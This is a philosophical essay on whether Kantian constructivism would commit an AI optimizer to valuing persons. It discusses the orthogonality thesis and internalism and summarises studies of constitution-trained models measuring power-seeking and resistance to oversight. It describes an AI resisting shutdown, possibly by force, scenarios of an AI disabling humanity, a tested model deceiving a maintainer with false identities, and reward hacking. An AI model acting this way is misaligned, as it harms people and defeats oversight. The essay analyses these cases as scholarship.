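Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency "thin enough to be uncontroversial", although some Kantians remain optimistic. Samuel traces the consensus to the dispute over Enoch's shmagent, in which critics such as Tiffany and Karl Schafer argued that inescapable norms are too minimal to support morality.

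Samuel thinks that people who dismiss Kantian constructivism for this reason have misunderstood its purpose. On his reading, Korsgaard was less concerned to find objective moral truths without appealing to mysterious facts than to explain how agents are connected to their reasons. She wanted to avoid what he calls normative alienation. An agent would be alienated from her reasons if they could leave her completely unmoved, had no rational authority over her, or were impossible for her to discover. If moral reasons come from Ana's own capacity to decide what to do, she is not alienated from them in any of these ways.

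If he is right, the Kantian can choose the rich definition without undermining her aim, which is to explain why morality matters to beings like Ana. But her explanation of how reasons apply to agents then doesn't cover the optimizer, which isn't an agent under that definition.

Samuel also uses one of Korsgaard's own objections against her. She rejected the argument from consistency partly because it would mean that Ana owes it to herself, not to Tom, to stop playing. Samuel worries that if all our duties to others ultimately came from our relation to ourselves, we would likewise owe them to ourselves rather than to others. He prefers the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel's idea that nobody is an agent except through mutual recognition with actual other people.

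This makes the argument even harder to apply to the optimizer. A machine that had never recognized anyone, or been recognized by anyone, would not be an agent however well it planned. A language-model agent has learned from human writing and may deal with people all day, but it is unclear whether that amounts to recognition on either side. Samuel also accepts that Kantians can't derive determinate duties from agency alone, and thinks the most promising approach is to look to actual forms of social life. His view may well describe human morality better than Korsgaard's, but it is less likely to yield a conclusion that holds for every rational agent.

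### Could an intelligent system fail to question its goal?

The Kantian's best reply to the dilemma is that a sufficiently intelligent optimizer would meet the rich definition of agency. Demolishing a town against the will of its inhabitants takes a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps nothing could have that understanding without also being able to question its own ends.

Müller and Cannon's work supports this reply, although they don't themselves argue that intelligent machines would be moral. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal, from general intelligence, the kind humans have. General intelligence includes the ability to step outside a task and consider whether something else matters more. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

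Müller and Cannon illustrate the distinction with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine assume it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also seem to assume it could never think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary, because a program that can work out that electricity is relevant to Go should also be able to work out that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

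But a program with a fixed goal could have any of these thoughts. AlphaGo+++ might know a great deal about ethics and predict perfectly which things people would rank above a game of Go. The orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon criticize, implies only that a system can have such thoughts and keep its goal.

If the paperclip optimizer did examine its goal, it could judge that goal only by the number of paperclips. Adopting another goal would almost always result in far fewer paperclips, so the optimizer would keep the one it has. People, by contrast, have many values and can use some of them to criticize others. Müller and Cannon observe that we often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. A system with a single final goal never has that reason to reflect.

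Even people with many values may examine a goal and keep it. Ana could spend a summer wondering whether music deserves so much of her life, and go back to the bass more devoted than before. Müller and Cannon reply to doubts about reflection by pointing out that humans sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. That shows that general intelligence is compatible with revising goals, but not that every general intelligence would revise them or that the revisions would favor persons.

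Another of their examples suggests that a system could be very flexible without questioning its final goal. A foot soldier finds ways to carry out his orders, while a general must keep deciding which objectives matter now, and may give up a battle to win the war. The general needs much broader intelligence than the soldier, but nothing in her job, as they describe it, requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, the optimizer could abandon a factory, befriend its rivals or stop production for ten years, all for the sake of paperclips.

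Whether general intelligence requires the ability to question one's ends therefore depends on what "general" means. It might mean success in a very wide range of environments. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximize its rewards in such a range, cannot revise what counts as a reward, as Müller and Cannon acknowledge. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but the model shows that great breadth and a fixed goal are logically compatible. "General" might instead mean having every cognitive ability that humans have. General intelligence would then include the ability to question one's ends by definition, but the Kantian would still have to show that a machine needs all those abilities to demolish a town.

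A moral realist can give Müller and Cannon this answer, since she can accept Bostrom's point that a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. So the answer doesn't require relativism, the view that one goal is as good as another, though Müller and Cannon suspect it does.

If Müller and Cannon were right about general intelligence, claim 1 would become much more plausible for very capable machines. Such a machine might no longer be an optimizer in the sense used here, since its goal would be open to revision. But it would still need a reason to value persons, and whether it had one would depend on claims 2 and 3. A machine that questioned its goal and found nothing against it would be in the same position as a Mafioso who has thought hard about his code of honor.

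### Current machines and possible machines

Recent writers on artificial agency reach very different conclusions, partly because their claims cover different ranges of machines. Formosa and colleagues limit their negative claims to current machines. They regard a bacterium as a basic agent because it continually adjusts itself to its surroundings to survive, but they deny that today's AI systems are agents even in this sense, because these systems pursue objectives that people programmed into them. They also deny that these systems have full autonomy, which requires setting one's own goals, having a range of worthwhile options, and reflecting critically on one's values.

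Formosa and colleagues' argument against basic agency is the weaker part of their case. The bacterium got its goal from natural selection, just as the machine got its goal from engineers. At the symposium, Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. Formosa and colleagues also describe language models as merely reactive, which fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that gathers information and changes its plans. But only their claim about critical reflection matters for Korsgaard's argument, and the evidence on whether current systems reflect critically is hard to interpret.

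Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility that a future system could have a limited kind of moral agency, perhaps by combining built-in ethical principles with learning from cases. They suggest that it might do this without being conscious, and that it would then have duties without being owed any, because only a conscious being can register harm to its interests. A Kantian who follows Korsgaard would find this hard to accept, because on her argument the capacity that puts a system under moral obligations also makes it an end in itself.

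Chai and Railton likewise describe current systems and expect that description to change. Agency doesn't require that someone else set an agent's goals, since humans and other animals modify their final goals as well as their plans. Chai and Railton also propose that the law could treat AI agents much as it treats corporations, which can follow or violate norms without having a unified mind. This may be a sensible way to regulate machines, but it doesn't require them to be agents in Korsgaard's sense. A fine can influence any system that avoids losses, whether or not it sees a reason to obey the law.

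Sarma argues that norms can't govern a system if each step it takes consists in maximizing an objective, however large or capable the system becomes. To follow a norm, an agent must refuse to cross some boundaries, whatever it could gain by crossing them, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. If accuracy adds 100 to a maximizing system's reward, the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as it can gain 101 by pleasing the user instead.

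Kantians say that persons are not exchangeable for other goods. Suppose an optimizer could make more paperclips by demolishing a town of 200 people, and its designers have added the townspeople to its utility function, counting each life as equal to 1,000 paperclips. The optimizer will spare the town if demolition would bring 100,000 extra paperclips, but not if it would bring 300,000. It gives the townspeople's lives some weight, but it doesn't treat them as ends, because it would exchange them for enough paperclips.

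Sarma's argument is persuasive about such maximizers, but it doesn't obviously extend to language models, which are Sarma's main target. Engineers use a reward to adjust a model during training, and the finished model normally generates text without using that reward. Training may therefore have shaped all the model's dispositions even though the model isn't maximizing anything when it answers a question. Designers could also give an optimizer a strict order of priorities, in which avoiding deaths comes first and paperclips only break ties, so that no number of paperclips would outweigh a death. Sarma thinks such orderings conceal a threshold at which the system begins to trade one value for another, but a strict ordering has no such threshold. Sarma also allows that a machine with a different architecture could respond to norms.

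Hanna is the only one of these writers who excludes all digital machines. In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, a 2025 conference paper, he argues that no machine could ever be conscious or intelligent. A "Kantbot" is a digital model of Kant that would equal his achievements. Hanna holds that consciousness and intelligence belong to whole living animals, and he counts free will and practical agency as parts of intelligence. If he is right, claim 1 is false of every digital system, so Korsgaard's argument could never bind one.

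His opponents reject his main premise. As he points out, we know how to produce minds by having children, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. Some of his further arguments prove too little. He says that Kant could pretend to be a machine but a machine could not, because nothing can pretend to be what it already is. By the same reasoning, Kant could not have pretended to be Kant, and this was no defect in his agency. A machine also wouldn't need to write anything as good as the *Critique of Pure Reason* to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

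### The optimizer on the Humean view

Street's theory allows an agent to value anything, but it too applies only to valuers, so it does not avoid these difficulties. If the optimizer merely ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, it has no practical standpoint from which reasons could follow. It then has no reason to destroy the town, to spare it, or even to buy wire.

This also changes how we should describe the mistakes in the original example. If the optimizer foresaw both totals correctly and made fewer paperclips anyway, it would be malfunctioning, like a clock running slow. We could criticize the machine by its designers' standards, but it would not have failed to do what it had reason to do.

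However, Street requires less of a valuer than Korsgaard does of a reflective agent. The simple organism in Street's example values its own survival and never wonders whether survival is worth having. A machine might value paperclips in the same unreflective way. On Street's view, it would then have a reason to destroy the town, while Korsgaard's argument would not apply to it.

The people who built and equipped the machine are agents by any of these definitions, whether or not the machine is. Korsgaard would say that the engineers who gave it its goal and the owners who gave it bulldozers must treat the townspeople as ends. On Street's view, most engineers and owners would have strong reason to keep the machine away from the town, because most people value their neighbors' lives far more than paperclips.

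## Whether a rational commitment would change what an AI does

Engineers and owners would have less to worry about if the machine's own commitments kept it away from the town. Suppose that Korsgaard's argument is sound and that the optimizer is the kind of agent it addresses. The optimizer is then committed to valuing the townspeople, and it would make a mistake of reason by destroying their town. But this protects them only if three further things happen:

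1. The optimizer recognizes that it has the commitment.
2. Recognizing it gives the optimizer some motivation to spare the town.
3. This motivation prevails over its goal of making paperclips.

People can fail at any of these points. Tom thinks it is wrong to make an animal suffer just to save money, so he once reported a man for keeping a dog in a cage too small for it to turn round in. He also buys the cheapest eggs in the shop, which come from hens in cages just as cramped. For years he doesn't notice that his belief applies to the hens too. Then Ana points it out, and he can't find any relevant difference. He might admit this and not care. Or he might feel guilty every time he shops and still buy the cheap eggs.

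After talking to Ana, Tom knows that his values are inconsistent but doesn't change them. He can still plan his week and do his job. He could also make his values consistent in the wrong way, by deciding that the dog's suffering doesn't matter either. If Korsgaard is right, an agent can't become consistent by deciding that persons don't matter, because anything else it values will commit it to valuing them again. But it can still remain inconsistent, as Tom does.

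A very capable system would probably find recognition the easiest of the three. It could work through Korsgaard's argument faster than any philosopher and see that it is sound, as we are assuming it is. But it might never consider the argument, because doing so wouldn't help it make paperclips, and a commitment it hasn't noticed won't by itself change what it does. On Street's account, Joe has a reason to catch the last train even if he has never heard of it, but he can't act on that reason until he learns about the train.

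### What internalism would add

Internalism is the view that accepting a reason brings some motivation to act on it. If internalism is true, Tom can't sincerely conclude that he has a reason to buy different eggs yet remain completely indifferent to buying them. The optimizer likewise couldn't accept that it has a reason to spare the town without being at least slightly inclined to do so.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines an argument by Olle Häggström that relies on internalism about moral judgments, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are objective moral truths and they are knowable, a superintelligence would know them and, if internalism is true, would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral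 realism and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, but realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about the effects of making one. A professor might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and have no inclination to avoid it. Internalists don't deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong, perhaps because she uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. They can say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips.

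Häggström could answer that a system unable to make genuine moral judgments lacks some knowledge, and so isn't a superintelligence. But this would make good motivation part of the definition of "superintelligence", and engineers might still build a machine that could outplan everyone but lacked good motivation. A strict internalist would say that an indifferent optimizer has failed to recognize its commitment, and others would say that it has recognized the commitment and doesn't care, but the danger to the town is the same in both cases.

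Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Korsgaard takes this kind of view in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), where she argues that reasons must be able to motivate us insofar as we are rational, but allows that rage, grief or depression can stop them from doing so. On her view, a fully rational optimizer would be moved by its commitment to the townspeople. But a particular machine might not be, because it can be irrational in this respect and still plan very well.

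Internalism also leaves open how strong the motivation is. Suppose that accepting Korsgaard's argument makes the optimizer willing to give up to 5,000 paperclips to spare the town. Sparing it would mean making 100,000 fewer, so the optimizer destroys the town, although it would have spared it if the difference had been 4,000.

### The range of possible goals

Armstrong defends his restricted version of the orthogonality thesis without taking a position on moral realism. One view he opposes is Kornai's, which starts from Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. As Armstrong describes it, the argument is meant to show that agents will in fact do so. But if Gewirth's argument is sound, it shows that an agent contradicts itself when it does not respect them. That doesn't mean agents will respect them, since people often contradict themselves.

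Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory, such as AIXI, which would pursue whatever reward someone gave it. Since nobody could build AIXI, he then imagines a designer with unlimited resources trying to build a real-world system with a particular goal. Anyone who thinks that no highly intelligent system could have that goal must say that this designer would fail, and that a determined human society would fail even with a million years to work on the problem.

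He then turns to systems of roughly human ability. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, and he thinks engineers who could build such a system could probably give it almost any of them. They could go further by using threats. People will do nearly anything at gunpoint, and a designer could build the same kind of threat into a single system, with one part counting paperclips and punishing the other whenever the count was too low. A Kantian could say that the threatened part, which values its own survival, is committed to valuing persons, but it would still make the paperclips.

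The thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman systems, because the process of creating them might push all their goals in the same direction. Armstrong replies that, to refute the thesis, this would have to happen even if the designers knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent system with any goal could ask the Oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best served that goal. Together they would act as a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who rejects the thesis must also hold that nobody could build an Oracle.

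These arguments make it hard to believe that intelligence alone guarantees good goals. Armstrong acknowledges that they don't prove the thesis for systems we could build. They are strongest as a challenge to his opponents, who must explain what would prevent a competent designer from building an intelligent system without good goals.

### Moral truths that motivate

One possible explanation is that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. To turn a town into paperclips against the residents' will, a system usually has to predict what they will do. People act partly on their understanding of morality, so perhaps nothing could predict them accurately without understanding the same moral truths. If so, a system capable of carrying out the plan would no longer want to. It could still have strange goals that didn't affect anyone, but this argument would rule out a large share of possible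 agents, including most of the dangerous ones.

The argument fails if a system can predict people without grasping moral truths. An atheist can predict when her neighbors will fast by learning their beliefs about God, without sharing them. Likewise, the optimizer needs to know what the townspeople think is wrong, not whether they are right. If it is powerful enough to ignore their resistance, it may not even need to know what they think.

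Peter Railton has suggested a more modest connection between intelligence and morality, which Dung discusses. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, and Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, systems that become highly intelligent will normally acquire moral abilities too. Dung objects that moral ability doesn't guarantee moral motivation, since a system might answer every moral question correctly and have no wish to act on the answers.

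The reply to Railton depends on a view about motivation that a Kantian would reject. According to Dung, defenders of the orthogonality thesis assume that a superintelligence can be motivated only by what contributes to goals it already has. Kantians think that reasoning can produce a new motive, so that someone who understands why she owes another person the truth can come to want to tell it, even if lying would serve all her previous goals. Humans sometimes seem to change their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't change. But people have gone on hunger strike for political causes, and it is hard to see those causes as means to food or oxygen. His other suggestion, that machines may differ from humans in this respect, is more plausible.

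He supports it with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward chosen by its designers. Systems can be trained to be very good at maximizing many different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by circling indefinitely instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce skill across a wide range of real-world tasks. A trained system also needn't have the reward as its goal, so the evidence shows more about which behaviors training can produce than about the system's ultimate goals.

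A Kantian constructivist can therefore accept Armstrong's restricted thesis and Dung's conclusion that a superintelligence need not be moral. She can agree that the optimizer could exist, understand her argument perfectly, and destroy the town anyway. She only has to hold that understanding the argument could motivate it. But as a constructivist, she can't appeal to independent moral truths that motivate everyone who understands them. She can say that a fully rational agent would act on its commitments, but a very intelligent agent might not be fully rational.

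### What valuing persons would require

Suppose the optimizer recognizes its commitment and acts on it. If the townspeople have the kind of standing Korsgaard describes, the optimizer can't demolish their homes, trick them into leaving or force them to sell. It can make them an offer, but it has to accept a refusal. It may also have to help them sometimes, even when that means fewer paperclips.

The argument is less reassuring if the townspeople want to switch the machine off. The machine would have a reason to object, because the argument also commits it to valuing its own rational nature. It would be allowed to try to persuade them, but normally not to lie to them or lock them out of the control room. But Kant allowed people to use force against those who wrongfully interfere with their freedom, and a machine that regarded a shutdown as an attack on a person might think this permission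 applied to it.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues more generally that an AI can follow a respectable moral theory without being safe. Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Most versions include strong rules against harming people. D'Alessandro thinks these rules could make an AI dangerous, even though they make deontology seem a promising basis for safe AI.

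His main example concerns moderate deontology, on which it is much more important not to harm people than to benefit them. Having a child creates someone who will experience both pleasure and pain. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are vastly greater, and an ordinary life isn't that good, then having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this argument might expect humans to make it help create enormous numbers of new people, for example by colonizing other planets. On some versions of deontology, it could disable humanity now to avoid committing what it regarded as a much greater wrong later. On others, it couldn't use force but could try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might be far more persuasive than any human.

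Some other versions of deontology reject adding up harms to different people. On one such view, an agent who can save either a large group or a small one should toss a coin weighted by the size of each group. D'Alessandro points out that an AI following this rule would have a one-in-three chance of choosing human extinction over the death of half the population.

Neither example is specifically Kantian, and D'Alessandro gives much less space to strict Kantian duties. A strict duty not to kill would forbid an AI to kill people now to avoid doing something worse later. But it would also forbid killing one innocent person to save a million. Korsgaard has argued for a partial exception to such duties that permits an otherwise wrong act, such as lying to a murderer, if doing the right thing would make one a tool of evil. D'Alessandro suggests that an AI opposed to procreation might use this exception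 to justify neutralizing anyone who wanted its help in creating more people.

This case is very different from lying to a murderer, and nothing in Korsgaard's argument for valuing rational nature implies that having children is evil. But the example shows that an exception for dealing with evil is only as safe as the system's judgment of what is evil. Humans who reach a monstrous conclusion usually take it as a sign that they have made a mistake. D'Alessandro doubts we can count on an AI to do the same.

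Adding a rule that the AI must never cause serious harm wouldn't solve the problem. Almost anything it does has some small chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that followed the rule literally would be unable to act. Its designers could allow acts whose risk fell below a certain level, but the rule would then give no guidance when every option was above that level, for example if the AI had to choose between an option that would kill a thousand people and one that would kill everyone. D'Alessandro concludes only that teaching machines morality doesn't guarantee safety, not that it is pointless.

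### Kantian rules supplied by designers

An AI could follow Kantian rules without being committed to them in Korsgaard's sense. If engineers install a program that blocks every plan to deceive people, the system won't carry out such plans, whether or not it is an agent. If they later remove the program, the system's behavior may change. But if Korsgaard's argument applies to the system, its commitment stays the same, because that commitment comes from being an agent.

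Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, provides a set of rules that designers might use. He translates Kant's universal-law test into formal logic, following an interpretation that Korsgaard and O'Neill have defended. The test applies to a maxim, which states what an agent will do and for what purpose. It works as follows:

1. Take the agent's maxim.
2. Suppose that everyone with the same purpose acts in the same way.
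3. Ask whether the action would still achieve the agent's purpose. If it wouldn't, the agent can't consistently will both the maxim and the universal law, and the maxim is impermissible.

In one of Olson's examples, Karli wants money to travel and plans to borrow it from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who wanted money to travel made such promises, lenders would stop believing them, and Karli wouldn't get the money. Olson proves formally that her maxim is impermissible, given some ordinary facts about lending. He does the same for murdering a rival candidate to get a job and for never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. The last proof works slightly differently. A rational agent must be alive to will anything, and staying alive requires help from others, so Karli can't consistently will that nobody ever helps anyone.

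The method lets a program reach moral verdicts without a list of forbidden actions, but it may not protect the town. The optimizer's maxim is to demolish a town in order to make more paperclips. Even if every agent with that purpose did the same, demolishing this town might still produce 100,000 extra paperclips. The test would produce a contradiction if rival paperclip makers were likely to seize the metal first or demolish the optimizer's factory, but without such rivals it would permit the demolition. The test also might not require the optimizer to help anyone, because a self-sufficient machine doesn't need other agents to keep it running.

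Olson also acknowledges that someone has to supply the maxim, and that the way they describe it can change the result. If they describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, the test may allow it. Choosing the right description probably requires moral judgment, which the method was supposed to make less necessary. Kant's Formula of Humanity would protect the townspeople more directly, but Olson considers it less formal and says that an earlier attempt to formalize it relied on a subjective notion of how actions affect people.

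### Models trained on ethical constitutions

Designers can also train a language model on examples that reflect an ethical theory. Two studies from 2026 used Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. Researchers then train the target model on the rewritten answers.

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four constitutions: a consequentialist one, a deontological one, one based on Aristotle's account of virtue, and a "subordinate" one instructing the model to serve ends set by humans. The deontological constitution, based on a simple version of Kant's ethics, presented moral rules as categorical and prohibited treating persons merely as instruments.

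They started with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and trained it to be helpful without regard for safety. More than 90% of its responses on a standard safety test were unsafe. They then trained separate copies under each constitution on 1,000 examples, half ordinary requests and half harmful ones. For some copies, the harmful requests were of many kinds, while for others they involved only harassment or only illegal acts.

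All the copies became safer, even on kinds of harm that their training left out. The worst of the narrowly trained copies still gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Among the broadly trained copies, the virtuous one was the safest and the subordinate one the least safe. The Kantian and consequentialist copies were in between and did not differ significantly from each other.

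The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements associated with the different outlooks. The Kantian models tended to agree with deontological statements and agreed least with utilitarian ones. On a simple measure of how well a model matched its own constitution, they scored 6 out of 8 after broad training and 8 out of 8 after narrow training. So a fairly small amount of Kantian training affected both what the models refused to do and which principles they endorsed. But these were small models answering questions, and it is much easier to agree that one has a duty to follow moral rules than to follow them when that requires a sacrifice.

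The other study, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026), compared the virtuous and subordinate constitutions with a generic one that told the model to be helpful and harmless. It didn't test a Kantian constitution. The researchers used Mistral-7B and two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large, and measured agreement with 779 statements about such things as wanting power and resisting human oversight. They also placed some of the larger models in simulated workplaces. In 50 conversations, a user pressed the model to give up some control or resource. In 240 other scenarios, the model learned of a decision affecting its work, such as a plan to replace it.

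Models trained on the virtuous constitution endorsed more of the risky statements than the other models did. The subordinate models resisted human decisions least but were more willing to help users do harm. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that making an AI more obedient may reduce the risk that it will act against humans but increase the risk that humans will misuse it.

Part of this result comes from the constitutions themselves. The virtuous one tells the model to evaluate every instruction rather than treat it as a command, so it is not surprising that the model resisted more. The measure of resistance in the 240 scenarios is also very broad, since it counts both blackmail and requests to reconsider a decision. A Kantian would object only to the blackmail. A constitution that told a model to value its own rational nature might have similar effects, but neither study tested this. The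 study with the Kantian constitution didn't measure attitudes to power or oversight.

The models in both studies changed because researchers trained them on different answers, and the same method made some of them more consequentialist. Neither study required a model to discover that its own ends committed it to valuing persons. The results are therefore evidence about how training affects conduct, and they would be the same whether or not Korsgaard's argument is sound.

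### Misconduct and commitment

In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model under test had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Kantians regard deception as one of the clearest ways of treating a person merely as a means.

If the model was an agent in the sense that Korsgaard's argument requires, and the argument is sound, it violated a commitment. If it wasn't such an agent, it had no commitment to violate. The maintainer would have received the same messages in either case. Good behavior wouldn't show whether a model has the commitment either, because a model can be honest with maintainers just because its developers trained it to be.

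Such cases count against the prediction that capable systems will treat people well because reason requires it. But a model that deceives someone doesn't cast doubt on Korsgaard's argument, just as an accountant who knowingly enters a false total doesn't cast doubt on arithmetic. To show that the model had no commitment to the maintainer, a critic would have to find a false premise or an invalid step in the argument, or show that the model wasn't a valuer.
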